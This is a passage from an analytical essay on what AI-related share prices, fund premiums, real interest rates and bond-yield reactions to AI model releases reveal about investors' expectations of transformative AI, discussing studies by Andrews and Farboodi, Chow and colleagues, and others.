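By then the Fundrise fund seemed underpriced instead. At the June valuation, Anthropic made up $4.85 of the fund's $21.70 in assets per share. At the offering price of $83, that stake would have been worth about $7 after allowing for newly issued Anthropic shares. A buyer at $14.30 was therefore paying about $7 for the fund's other assets, which it had valued at $16.85 in June and which included roughly $5 of cash and bonds. Some discount was reasonable, because the fund charges 1.85% a year, owns many of its stakes through outside vehicles that may be slow to sell, and may have changed its holdings since June. But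 the price went from 31 times reported assets to two-thirds of them within eight months, and a change that large mostly reflects demand for the fund's shares and how many are available.

Funds that own private technology companies do not always trade at a premium. Robinhood Ventures Fund II, which invests in very young start-ups, opened 10% below its offer price in August 2026, as *Robinhood’s Second Venture BDC Lists at a Discount* (2026) reports. Few people would have recognised its holdings. The Fundrise fund's collapse may also have made buyers more careful.

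### Why informed traders leave errors in place

Palm's price was visibly wrong, and profiting from it looked simple. A trader could buy one 3Com share for about $82, borrow one and a half Palm shares and sell them for about $145. When 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the trader would return the borrowed ones, keep the $63 difference and still own the rest of 3Com. The trade was hard to make because so few Palm shares were in public hands that lenders charged a great deal or had none to lend. Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* sums up Lamont and Thaler's view that such an error requires both irrational investors and costs that stop others from trading against them.

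Even a trader who can borrow the shares and is right that they are overpriced may lose money. Suppose someone had sold Fundrise shares short during the March rise at $100, more than five times their asset value. At the $575 peak, they would have been losing $475 a share. Lenders of shares demand more collateral as the price rises, so many traders would have had to close their positions before the collapse. A trader who held on until November would have made about $86 a share, minus eight months of borrowing fees.

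Professional investors face the same danger when their clients lose patience. The hedge fund firm Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares in the late 1990s. Its returns fell behind, it lost clients, and it announced in March 2000 that it would close, just as those shares peaked.

Many other hedge funds made the opposite choice. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) used quarterly filings in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* to show that hedge funds held a great deal of technology stock during the boom. The funds tended to reduce their holdings of individual companies before those companies' shares fell, so they caught much of the rise and avoided much of the decline. The filings do not show short positions, so some funds may have been less exposed than they seemed. Even so, the results suggest that skilled investors can add to overpricing even when they recognise it, if they expect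 others to push the price higher before it falls.

Barber and Odean cite a smaller example from Shanghai, where individuals bought shares that had just risen by the exchange's daily limit. A few professionals anticipated this demand, bought first and sold to the individuals, and prices returned to their earlier level within ten trading days.

Investors planned for something similar with the AI funds. In *Another Destiny?* (stwsactionthisday, 2026), an investor describes owning Destiny before it listed and selling every share for a multiple of its asset value. In February 2026 the same investor bought into the Fundrise fund at its asset value, hoping for another jump. The investor was betting on what other people would pay for a fund that held AI laboratories, not on what the laboratories would achieve. Early investors who sold at the mid-$30s price of early September would have missed the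 peak but still received well over the fund's $21.70 of reported assets per share.

A price that is too low is easier to correct, because traders only need to buy. On 24 November, five days after the post about Destiny's discount, the investment firm Saba Capital bought $5.1 million of the fund's shares at $24.25, according to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading* (2026). Anyone with cash can buy, but pessimists need to find someone to lend them shares, so hype is more likely to leave a price too high than too low.

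### How far this applies to the largest AI companies

Attention seems to influence individuals' share purchases as much in large companies as in small ones. When Barber and Odean split shares by company size, individuals were heavy net buyers of actively traded shares in every group. However, *Internet Search Intensity and Its Relation with Trading Activity and Stock Returns* finds that bursts of Google searches affect prices more when informed traders find mispricing harder to correct. Shares in Nvidia or Microsoft are about as easy to borrow and sell as any in the world, so attention probably affects their prices less.

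A rough calculation suggests that attention moves small companies' share prices more than large ones'. On the busiest days, individuals' buy-sell imbalance by value was about 22% for large companies and 32% for small ones. If individuals do a tenth of all the buying and selling in a large company's shares and half of it in a small company's, their purchases would exceed their sales by about 4% of the day's volume in the large company and 32% in the small one. If those net purchases move prices as much as van der Beck and colleagues estimate that fund purchases do, the large company's price would rise by 0.2% to 0.8% and the small company's by 1.5% to 3%. The proportions of trading are guesses, but a single day's attention is unlikely to have much effect on an implied forecast drawn from Nvidia's share price.

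Attention that lasts for years is harder to rule out. Barber and Odean compared each day's trading with the same share's average over the past year. A company that is always in the news has a high average, so a typical day of intense interest does not count as unusual. The studies are designed to detect bursts, so they would miss a constant supply of buyers who own Nvidia because it is the AI company they have heard of. The two-price test cannot detect these buyers either, because no second security carries the same claim on Nvidia's profits.

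Short selling is risky even when shares are cheap to borrow. Someone who believes a company worth trillions of dollars is 30% overpriced can easily borrow its shares, but the price may still double before it falls. Hedge funds in the late 1990s could have bet against large technology companies, but many chose to own them instead.

Anthropic has features of both groups. It is one of the most valuable companies in the world, but it sold only about 6% of its shares in the public offering, much as 3Com sold only a small fraction of Palm. Da and colleagues found that heavy searching for a company before it lists contributes to a large first-day rise and poor long-run returns. Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, just below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). AI shares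 in general were weak that month, and a few days of trading are not enough to tell whether the fall came from fading attention or bad news. The price will be easier to interpret once many more of the company's shares can be traded.

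## Using long-term interest rates instead

Government bonds avoid several of the problems with AI shares. No thematic AI fund buys them, they rarely attract people chasing AI hype, and their payments don't depend on which AI company succeeds. Fear of extinction lowers share prices, but the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) should rise whether people expect fast growth or extinction.

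People lend money so that they can spend it later. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years, or expects everyone to be dead by then, has little reason to save today. If enough people expect either outcome, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

### Deriving the rule

A bond that is certain to pay one dollar has a payoff of 1 in the pricing equation, so its price is the expected value of the discount factor, *m*. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because interpreting their prices requires estimating only how much people will value a future dollar, not what an asset will pay or who will capture the gains from AI.

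If everyone's spending will grow at a known rate *g* over the next year, *m* in Cochrane's standard version is β ÷ (1 + *g*)^γ. The buyer pays that much today for a dollar next year, so the bond yields (1 + *g*)^γ ÷ β − 1. When growth and impatience are small, this yield is close to impatience plus γ times growth.

If there is also a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the dollar, the bond is worth 1% less and yields about one percentage point more.

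Uncertainty about growth has the opposite effect. A dollar is worth most in futures where people are poor, so when those futures become more likely, people save more and accept a lower yield. Economists call this precautionary saving. If growth roughly follows a bell curve, the full rule is

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly extinction risk − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

The table applies the rule with impatience of 1% a year.

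| What people expect | γ | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Growth of 2% | 1 | 3% |
| Growth of 2%, extinction risk of 1% a year | 1 | 4% |
| Growth of 5% | 1 | 6% |
| Growth of 30% | 1 | 31% |
| Growth of 5% | 2 | 11% |
| Growth of 5%, give or take 20 points | 2 | 3% |

In the last row, "give or take" means the standard deviation. In ordinary times the standard deviation of growth might be two percentage points, which would lower the interest rate by less than a tenth of a point. AI could make it much larger if people don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs. Interest rates could then be low even if people expect much faster growth.

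### The 2023 conclusion and its evidence

In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues compared this rule with actual yields. The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year, and the 10-year rate was also 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond yielding −2.4%. They concluded that markets did not put a high probability on transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, so either it was further off than many researchers thought or markets were badly wrong.

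Their definition of transformative AI is much narrower than the one used here. It requires either world economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction.

The evidence that growth expectations affect rates comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They measured real rates in two ways. For countries that sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, such as TIPS in the US, they used the yields on those bonds. For a larger group of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

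When forecasters raised their expectations of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. At the average estimate, a shift in expected growth from 2% to 5% would add about 1.6 points to real rates. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes.

Real rates also had some success at forecasting growth. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade or more. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the charts provide much less evidence than their number of points suggests.

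Nobody has good data on how interest rates respond to extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Expecting extinction might have a stronger effect, because it also removes the motive to save for one's children.

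The later versions are more cautious. The subtitle of the 2023 essay stated that markets were not expecting such AI in the next 30 years. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, presents market prices as a way to forecast transformative AI but does not repeat that claim. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version that, by their account, links growth to medium-term rates and stresses that uncertainty can lower rates. Its appendix lists models in which faster expected growth leaves rates flat or lowers them.

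Basil Halperin, one of the three economists, described the method's limits in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks rates at this level are evidence against explosive growth arriving soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect. The Federal Reserve publishes daily estimates of real yields, so anyone can repeat the calculations below with newer figures.

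Long-term interest rates could therefore miss a large change in growth. After thirty years, an economy growing at 5% a year would be more than four times as large, while one growing at 2% would not quite have doubled. AI that caused this difference would be transformative by the definition used here, even if bond prices did not clearly reflect it in advance.

### How much a given probability adds

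The 31% rate in the table assumes everyone is certain that 30% growth will start immediately. Most forecasts give a probability that transformative AI will arrive by some date, and such a belief has a much smaller effect on yields.

To find the largest possible effect, suppose a payment is worth nothing once transformative AI has arrived, because everyone is dead or already has all they could want. If the chance of arrival before the bond matures is *p*, the bond loses that fraction of its value. Spreading the loss over the bond's life of *T* years gives

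extra yield = −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance of arrival before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year yield | Most it can add to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

These are upper limits because a payment cannot be worth less than zero. If growth jumps from 1.5% to 30% five years before a 30-year bond matures, spending at maturity is about 3.4 times what it would otherwise have been. With γ at 1, a dollar paid then is worth 29% of what it would otherwise be, and a 20% chance of this future adds only 0.5 percentage points to the yield.

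Yields ordinarily move by more than a 20% chance of transformative AI could explain. The 30-year real rate rose by more than twice that much in 2022, from below zero in March to 1.6% at the end of the year.

Another way to test a probability is to subtract its effect from the actual yield and check whether the remainder is plausible. This test uses the 10-year yield of 1.8% that Halperin quotes in another interview, Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*.

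| Bond | Chance of arrival before it matures | Actual real yield | Yield without that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 20% | 1.8% | −0.4% |
| 10-year | 50% | 1.8% | −5.1% |
| 30-year | 20% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
| 30-year | 50% | 2.75% | 0.4% |
| 30-year | 90% | 2.75% | −4.9% |

If bond investors saw a 50% chance of an event within ten years that would make money worthless, the 10-year real yield would be about −5.1%. That would be extraordinary, since even in March 2022, when rates were very low, the yield was only a little below −1%. The 10-year yield is therefore good evidence that investors do not think such an event is that likely. But a 20% chance would put the yield at about −0.4%, which would be unremarkable, so the yield cannot rule out a 20% chance.

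The 30-year yield is even less informative. Subtracting the effect of a 50% chance of transformative AI leaves a yield of 0.4%, close to the average for 2022. The 2023 conclusion was therefore too strong if it meant that investors gave transformative AI only a small chance over 30 years. Rates do conflict with forecasts that are both confident and early. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Chow and colleagues use as a benchmark, put the median arrival date at 2040 in a 2022 update. A 50% chance by then could have raised the yield on an 18-year bond by as much as 3.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from the actual yield of about 1.6% leaves −2.3%, well below anything the US had seen that year.

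Comparing interest rates across maturities helps narrow down when investors expect AI to arrive. In the same interview, Halperin gives the 30-year rate as 2.6%. Someone who lends for ten years at 1.8% has to earn about 3.0% a year over the following twenty to do as well as someone who lends for thirty years at 2.6%. If AI accounted for all of the difference between 1.8% and 3.0%, investors would be assigning at least a 21% chance to AI arriving in those twenty years. But lenders usually require a higher yield to tie up their money for longer, and that could explain the entire difference.

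*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) relies partly on the wrong maturity. It cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years", but a one-year rate reflects expectations for the next year only. It also cites the 30-year rate, which covers the right period but, as the table shows, cannot rule out a moderate probability of AGI.

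### Whether the people who buy bonds expect to gain

The rule treats everyone as one average person. If AI makes a few people very rich and leaves everyone else worried about their wages, most people will want to save more, which should lower rates.

In their essay, Chow and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that prices roughly reflect investors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so the people who expect to become rich would have the most influence. They also thought that growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless most people benefited.

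The economist Caleb Maresca reaches the opposite result in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Under the rule, with impatience at 1% and γ at 1, bond buyers who expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year will accept a real rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

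The disagreement depends on what the expected winners do before they become rich. If they sell government bonds or borrow to spend more now, rates should rise. If they own few bonds and cannot borrow against future gains, worried savers will determine the rate. Growth of 11% is also well short of the 30% that Chow and colleagues had in mind, so both sides could be right about their own scenario.

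An AI boom could also lower rates by increasing saving, even if people expect to be better off. In a model by Ricardo Caballero that Andrews and Farboodi cite, the gains go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they have and put some of that saving into safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi themselves found that yields fell around major AI model releases, which is one reason to take models like Caballero's seriously.

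An earlier model, in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicts the reverse. It assumes that AI systems take over work and that each household controls a share of them in proportion to its wealth when AI arrives, so households race to own capital beforehand. The additional saving lowers the return from using capital in production, but interest rates rise because capital also brings a claim on future AI labour. People give up that claim if they lend their money instead, so borrowers have to pay them more. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

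The two models make different assumptions about how people will share in the gains, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A high rate would still be some evidence that investors expect transformative AI, but a low rate is weaker evidence against it than the simple rule implies.

### What the extra growth consists of

Another objection is that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes this argument from Nicholas Decker. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves what a dollar can buy, a dollar may be more useful in the future, and people might save more to take advantage of that.

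Treatments that extend life are the clearest example. Someone who already owns everything they want of the goods sold today may have little use for another dollar until they can buy twenty more healthy years. Under the rule, if spending triples but new goods also make each dollar three times as useful, the value of a dollar does not change and expected growth no longer raises the interest rate, though extinction risk still would.

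A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* convincingly replies that new goods have historically slowed but not stopped the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people became richer. Most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would therefore probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. On this view, nobody can read beliefs about AI directly from interest rates, but low rates are still some evidence that most investors do not expect such AI soon.

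Cowen himself predicts that AI will push real rates up for a considerable period. His prediction is compatible with Decker's point if companies need huge amounts of money to build AI before consumers can buy any of the new goods.

### Other causes of high and low yields

A government that borrows more usually has to pay a higher yield to persuade investors to hold more of its bonds. A central bank can raise real rates to fight inflation, or lower long-term yields by buying bonds. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic and thinks monetary policy is probably the main reason. A 50% chance of transformative AI could not add that much to a 30-year yield.

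Ageing can hide a rise in interest rates caused by AI. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises the interest rate by increasing demand for capital, while longer lives lower it because people save more for longer retirements. With the values chosen for the model, ageing has the larger effect and the rate falls, so someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that AI was having no effect.

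Bonds are less exposed than shares to AI hype, but hype can still affect yields through companies' borrowing. Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion to help pay for data centres. Companies that borrow this way compete with the government for savings, which can raise yields even if the data centres never earn back their cost. If real yields rise while technology companies are borrowing record amounts, part of the rise may reflect spending already under way rather than beliefs about the distant future.

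Even TIPS yields measure real rates imperfectly, because they also compensate investors for the risk that rates will change and for holding bonds that are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds.

Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would outweigh all these influences. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth and expect it soon. It doesn't hold if they see a 20% chance of it over thirty years, because that would add at most 0.74 percentage points to long-term interest rates.

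### Bets that last for decades

Even if the rule is right, traders have to act on it before yields can reflect their beliefs. Chow and colleagues estimated very roughly that if markets were underestimating AI, traders could make $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Someone who expected rates to rise could short long-term bonds, or borrow cheaply now and repay later.

Like the one-dollar contract on transformative AI, though, such a bet pays off when money may be worth little or nothing. To enjoy the profit, a trader needs other investors to change their minds before then, and few firms will wait decades for that.

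If yields reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, a minority convinced that transformative AI is coming has some effect on them even if most traders ignore the question. Suppose the owners of 5% of wealth are certain of 30% growth and everyone else expects 2%. The average is 3.4%, and with γ at 1 the rule gives a real rate of 4.4% instead of 3%. Mild optimism among all investors could produce the same rate, so we couldn't tell from the rate how many people expected transformative AI.

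A trader may not have to wait decades to profit if yields start to rise early. Suppose that at the end of 2022 someone shorted an inflation-linked bond with a single payment due in thirty years. At a yield of 1.6%, each dollar of that payment cost about 62 cents. By the end of March 2026, the yield was 2.75% and the price had fallen to about 48 cents, a drop of 22% after inflation. The trader would have made money before borrowing costs, but monetary policy or government borrowing could account for the whole rise in yields.

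## Measuring how markets react to new AI models

The level of a bond yield reflects monetary policy and government borrowing as well as beliefs about AI. An event study tries to isolate the effect of those beliefs by measuring how yields change around the dates of AI news. Other news arrives on the same dates, but if it is unrelated to AI, it should raise yields about as often as it lowers them, so most of its effect should cancel out in an average over many dates.

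### Choosing dates, windows and comparisons

The release of a new AI model is a convenient event to study because the developer announces it publicly and the announcement is not mainly about money, but researchers can disagree about the date. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", move it to 11 December 2024, citing Google's list of changes. Some people also see a model before its release. For example, the evaluation group METR had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early.

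A long window around each release date captures leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news. Suppose the ten-year yield moves up or down by 6 basis points on an ordinary day, and daily moves are independent. The typical random movement then grows with the square root of the number of days in the window. Averaging over 30 separate releases divides it by the square root of 30.

| Window | Random movement around one release | Random movement in the average of 30 |
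|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 basis points | 2 |
| 31 days | 33 | 6 |
| 61 days | 47 | 9 |

If a release lowers yields by 10 basis points, nobody could detect the drop from a month of yields around a single release. Even the average of 30 releases would be barely distinguishable from chance over 61 days.

Releases also come close together. Suppose each one lowers yields by 2 basis points the day before, 4 on the day and 1 the day after, a total of 7. If two companies release models on a Tuesday and a Wednesday, yields fall by 2 on Monday, 6 on Tuesday, 5 on Wednesday and 1 on Thursday. Adding up the three days around each release gives falls of 13 and 12, nearly twice the true effect, because each sum includes part of the other release's effect.

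*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) deals with this by treating each day's change as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases, then solving for those effects. In the example, this recovers the 2, 4 and 1. The method is exact only if every release has the same effect, which is surely not true of real releases.

Finally, the researcher needs to know how much yields would have moved anyway. The usual method is to repeat the whole calculation with placebo dates, when no model came out, and check how often the result is as large as the real one.

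### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Of the 30 release dates, 16 are in 2025. The main analysis follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and a shorter version uses 15 days on each side. In the 30-day version, the average trading day falls in more than two release windows, so Andrews and Farboodi use Björkegren's method to separate the releases' effects.

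Yields on US government bonds fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell too.

Andrews and Farboodi tested these falls in two ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. This test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if laboratories rush to release models in response to each other. Second, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the spacing of the releases but requires later yield data, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

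Each test produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The p-values below include a correction for testing many maturities at once, since one maturity might look unusual by luck.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
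| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results is significant, and it uses the shorter window, although Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer the longer one. They suggest that the shorter window may deserve more attention because most of the fall happens inside it, but they learned that from the same data. Trying two windows also gives two chances of a low p-value. Doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this, and raises the random-date result for all releases from 0.039 to 0.078.

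The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that Andrews and Farboodi call "faster". They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that release on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The falls in yields are concentrated in these releases, and the random-date p-value is 0.014 even after the doubling.

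A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another could still be a coincidence, so Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases one by one. With the shorter window, yields tended to fall most for the releases that brought the forecast date forward the most. The rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. With the longer window it was 0.22, and the corrected p-value for the whole set of maturities rose from 0.003 to 0.441.

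Yields did not rise around the "slower" releases, although we might expect disappointing progress to raise yields if faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial explanation from another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose on average by 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones, so even the slower releases may have been mildly good news. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95% afterwards and had little room to rise.

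### Whether something else lowered yields

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Investors worried about banks buy government bonds, which lowers yields, so this one coincidence could have distorted the average.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the calculation, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. Yields still fell around the faster releases every time, but the fall was no longer statistically significant when some sets of two or three were left out. At long maturities, the fall remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of economic news. The same was true when they drew placebo dates only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions.

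These checks make it unlikely that a few coincidences produced the whole result, but the timing is harder to explain. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, and much of the fall came before the public could use the model. Early testers may have talked, and companies often hint at upcoming releases. But two or three weeks ahead is early for bond traders to react to a new model, and a fall with some other cause could look the same.

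### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear response to the same releases. Apart from brief departures early in the window, both moved about as they did around placebo dates, whether the news was faster or slower. Nvidia's price often moves by several percent in a day, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. Strong reactions in opposite directions could also average out to near zero, because an advance in AI is not always good for a company that sells AI chips.

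The clearest example is the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek appeared to have used far less computing power to build it. Investors worried that AI developers would need fewer expensive chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion.

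The invented firm from earlier, priced at 130 on a 10% chance that transformative AI makes it worth 400 rather than 100, shows how good news about AI can do this. Suppose a cheap new model persuades investors that the probability is really 15%, but also that competition will leave the firm worth only 200 if transformative AI arrives. The price becomes

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 200 = 115

The shares fall by 12% even though investors now think transformative AI is 1.5 times as likely as before. Someone who still assumed a value of 400 would conclude that the probability had dropped to 5%.

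Nvidia's fall also shows how the choice of event window can mislead. The fall came a week after R1's release, so a three-day window around the release would have missed it. Andrews and Farboodi's list also includes Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January and OpenAI's o3-mini on 31 January. Any window that starts a week before those releases includes the fall, even though neither model caused it.

### How much depends on which models count

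The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, included DeepSeek's releases and covered only 2023 and 2024, to avoid the tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025. Average yields fell by more than 12 basis points, and Andrews and Farboodi suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The 2026 version adds 2025, leaves DeepSeek out of the main list, and treats pessimism as only one of several explanations.

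Leaving out DeepSeek may matter because all the flagship models on the main list are closed, whereas DeepSeek and Meta published open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones from late 2022 to 2025, using the 15 trading days before and after each release. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

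The difference between open and closed releases is one of the paper's most precise results. In some tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier meaningfully changed the reaction.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Björkegren's list ends earlier and includes open models from Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. With so few releases, different lists can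 easily produce different patterns, and each new way of dividing them adds another chance of finding a pattern that isn't real.

If the difference between open and closed models is real, bond investors may care more about who profits from AI than about how capable it is. A closed model lets its owner charge for access, while an open one lets many companies offer the same service cheaply. Björkegren lists this as one of several possible explanations. Another is that open models lead more firms to borrow for their own computing equipment.

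Christensen and Rudebusch used much shorter windows, from the day before each release to the day after. They studied four estimates of the short-term real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Unlike yields themselves, these estimates exclude the extra return that lenders require for tying up their money. Between 2020 and 2025, the estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows. Across the windows for 26 AI releases, however, they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

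That is only about one basis point per release. The direction agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's result, but the small size suggests that most of their result comes from days outside the three-day window. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond manager PIMCO, uses a simpler count and finds a much larger total, with yields about 100 basis points lower over AI release days. Any estimate of the total effect of AI news on interest rates therefore depends on the choice of dates, windows and yields.

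### What the simple model infers

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the rule linking growth to interest rates to infer investors' beliefs from the fall in yields. They assume that people can insure themselves against every risk. They then look at forward rates, the rates implied today for loans that start in the future, because the rate on a loan that starts in ten years should depend little on next year's economy.

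Real forward rates for lending that starts ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average model release, compared with other dates. Rates could fall if investors came to expect slower growth, became less certain about growth, or saw a smaller chance of either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

Uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should lower the rates for longer loans more. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern across maturities of 11 to 20 years and set uncertainty aside. The model leaves

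change in forward rate = γ × change in expected growth + change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome

If growth explains the whole fall and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points per release. If the chance of an extreme outcome explains all of it, that chance fell by 0.098 points a year. A mixture of the two would also fit.

The numbers become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so investors who began by expecting 2% a year would now expect about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% in 2022. Without that chance, the long-term real yield at the end of 2022 would have been about −1.3% instead of 1.6%, which is possible but far below what most people would consider normal.

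This multiplication probably overstates the fall in yields, though, because this part of the study averages whole windows without correcting for overlap. It can therefore count the same fall more than once, as in the example of the Tuesday and Wednesday releases.

Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence that extreme outcomes alone can't explain the market reaction. Around the releases, ordinary government bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS with the same payment date, especially at longer maturities. The chance of extinction or limitless wealth cannot affect this price ratio, so investors must have changed their minds about something else. Lower expected inflation is the obvious candidate.

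### Reading the same fall as good news

The model's other explanation is that investors expect slower growth when AI advances faster than forecasters had thought. That is possible if they expect AI to replace workers without making the economy much more productive. But several economists have proposed ways for yields to fall even if investors expect AI to raise growth.

One of them is Maresca's model, in which AI makes the people who buy safe bonds poorer while the economy grows. PIMCO similarly suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs may save more. Andrews and Farboodi's test for uncertainty does not rule this out, because it concerns growth of the whole economy, and a worker can be confident of that growth and still worry about being laid off.

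*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) offers an explanation based on the extra saving by wealthy households mentioned earlier, which does not require anyone to become poorer. However, according to the paper's current summary, optimism first raises the real interest rate because companies need money to install equipment, and the rate is lower only once the equipment is in place.

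If a new AI model made investors expect both stages, we would expect short-term real yields to rise and long-term ones to fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that both fell around faster releases, and that short-term yields fell the most. Caballero's model could explain the fall in long-term yields, but it does not easily explain the larger fall in short-term ones.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue rises with growth, while much of government spending depends on how many people retire. The government then has more money left to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield for lending to it.

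They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt, which stood at $32.1 trillion. If the debt's average life is about six years, its yield has to fall by roughly 0.7 percentage points to raise its price that much. Their post gives a fall of 0.70 points in one place and 1.01 in another. It also gives both 1.07% and 1.53% as the rise in revenue when output grows by 1%. These discrepancies make the size of the effect less clear than its direction.

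In *The silent wager*, an analysis for the German state-owned bank KfW, Bales (2026) uses a fall of 30 basis points for each extra 0.1 points of growth and treats even that as an upper bound. The next table applies all three figures to the 9-basis-point fall in the ten-year yield over fifteen days, an average across 17 releases reported by Kung and colleagues.

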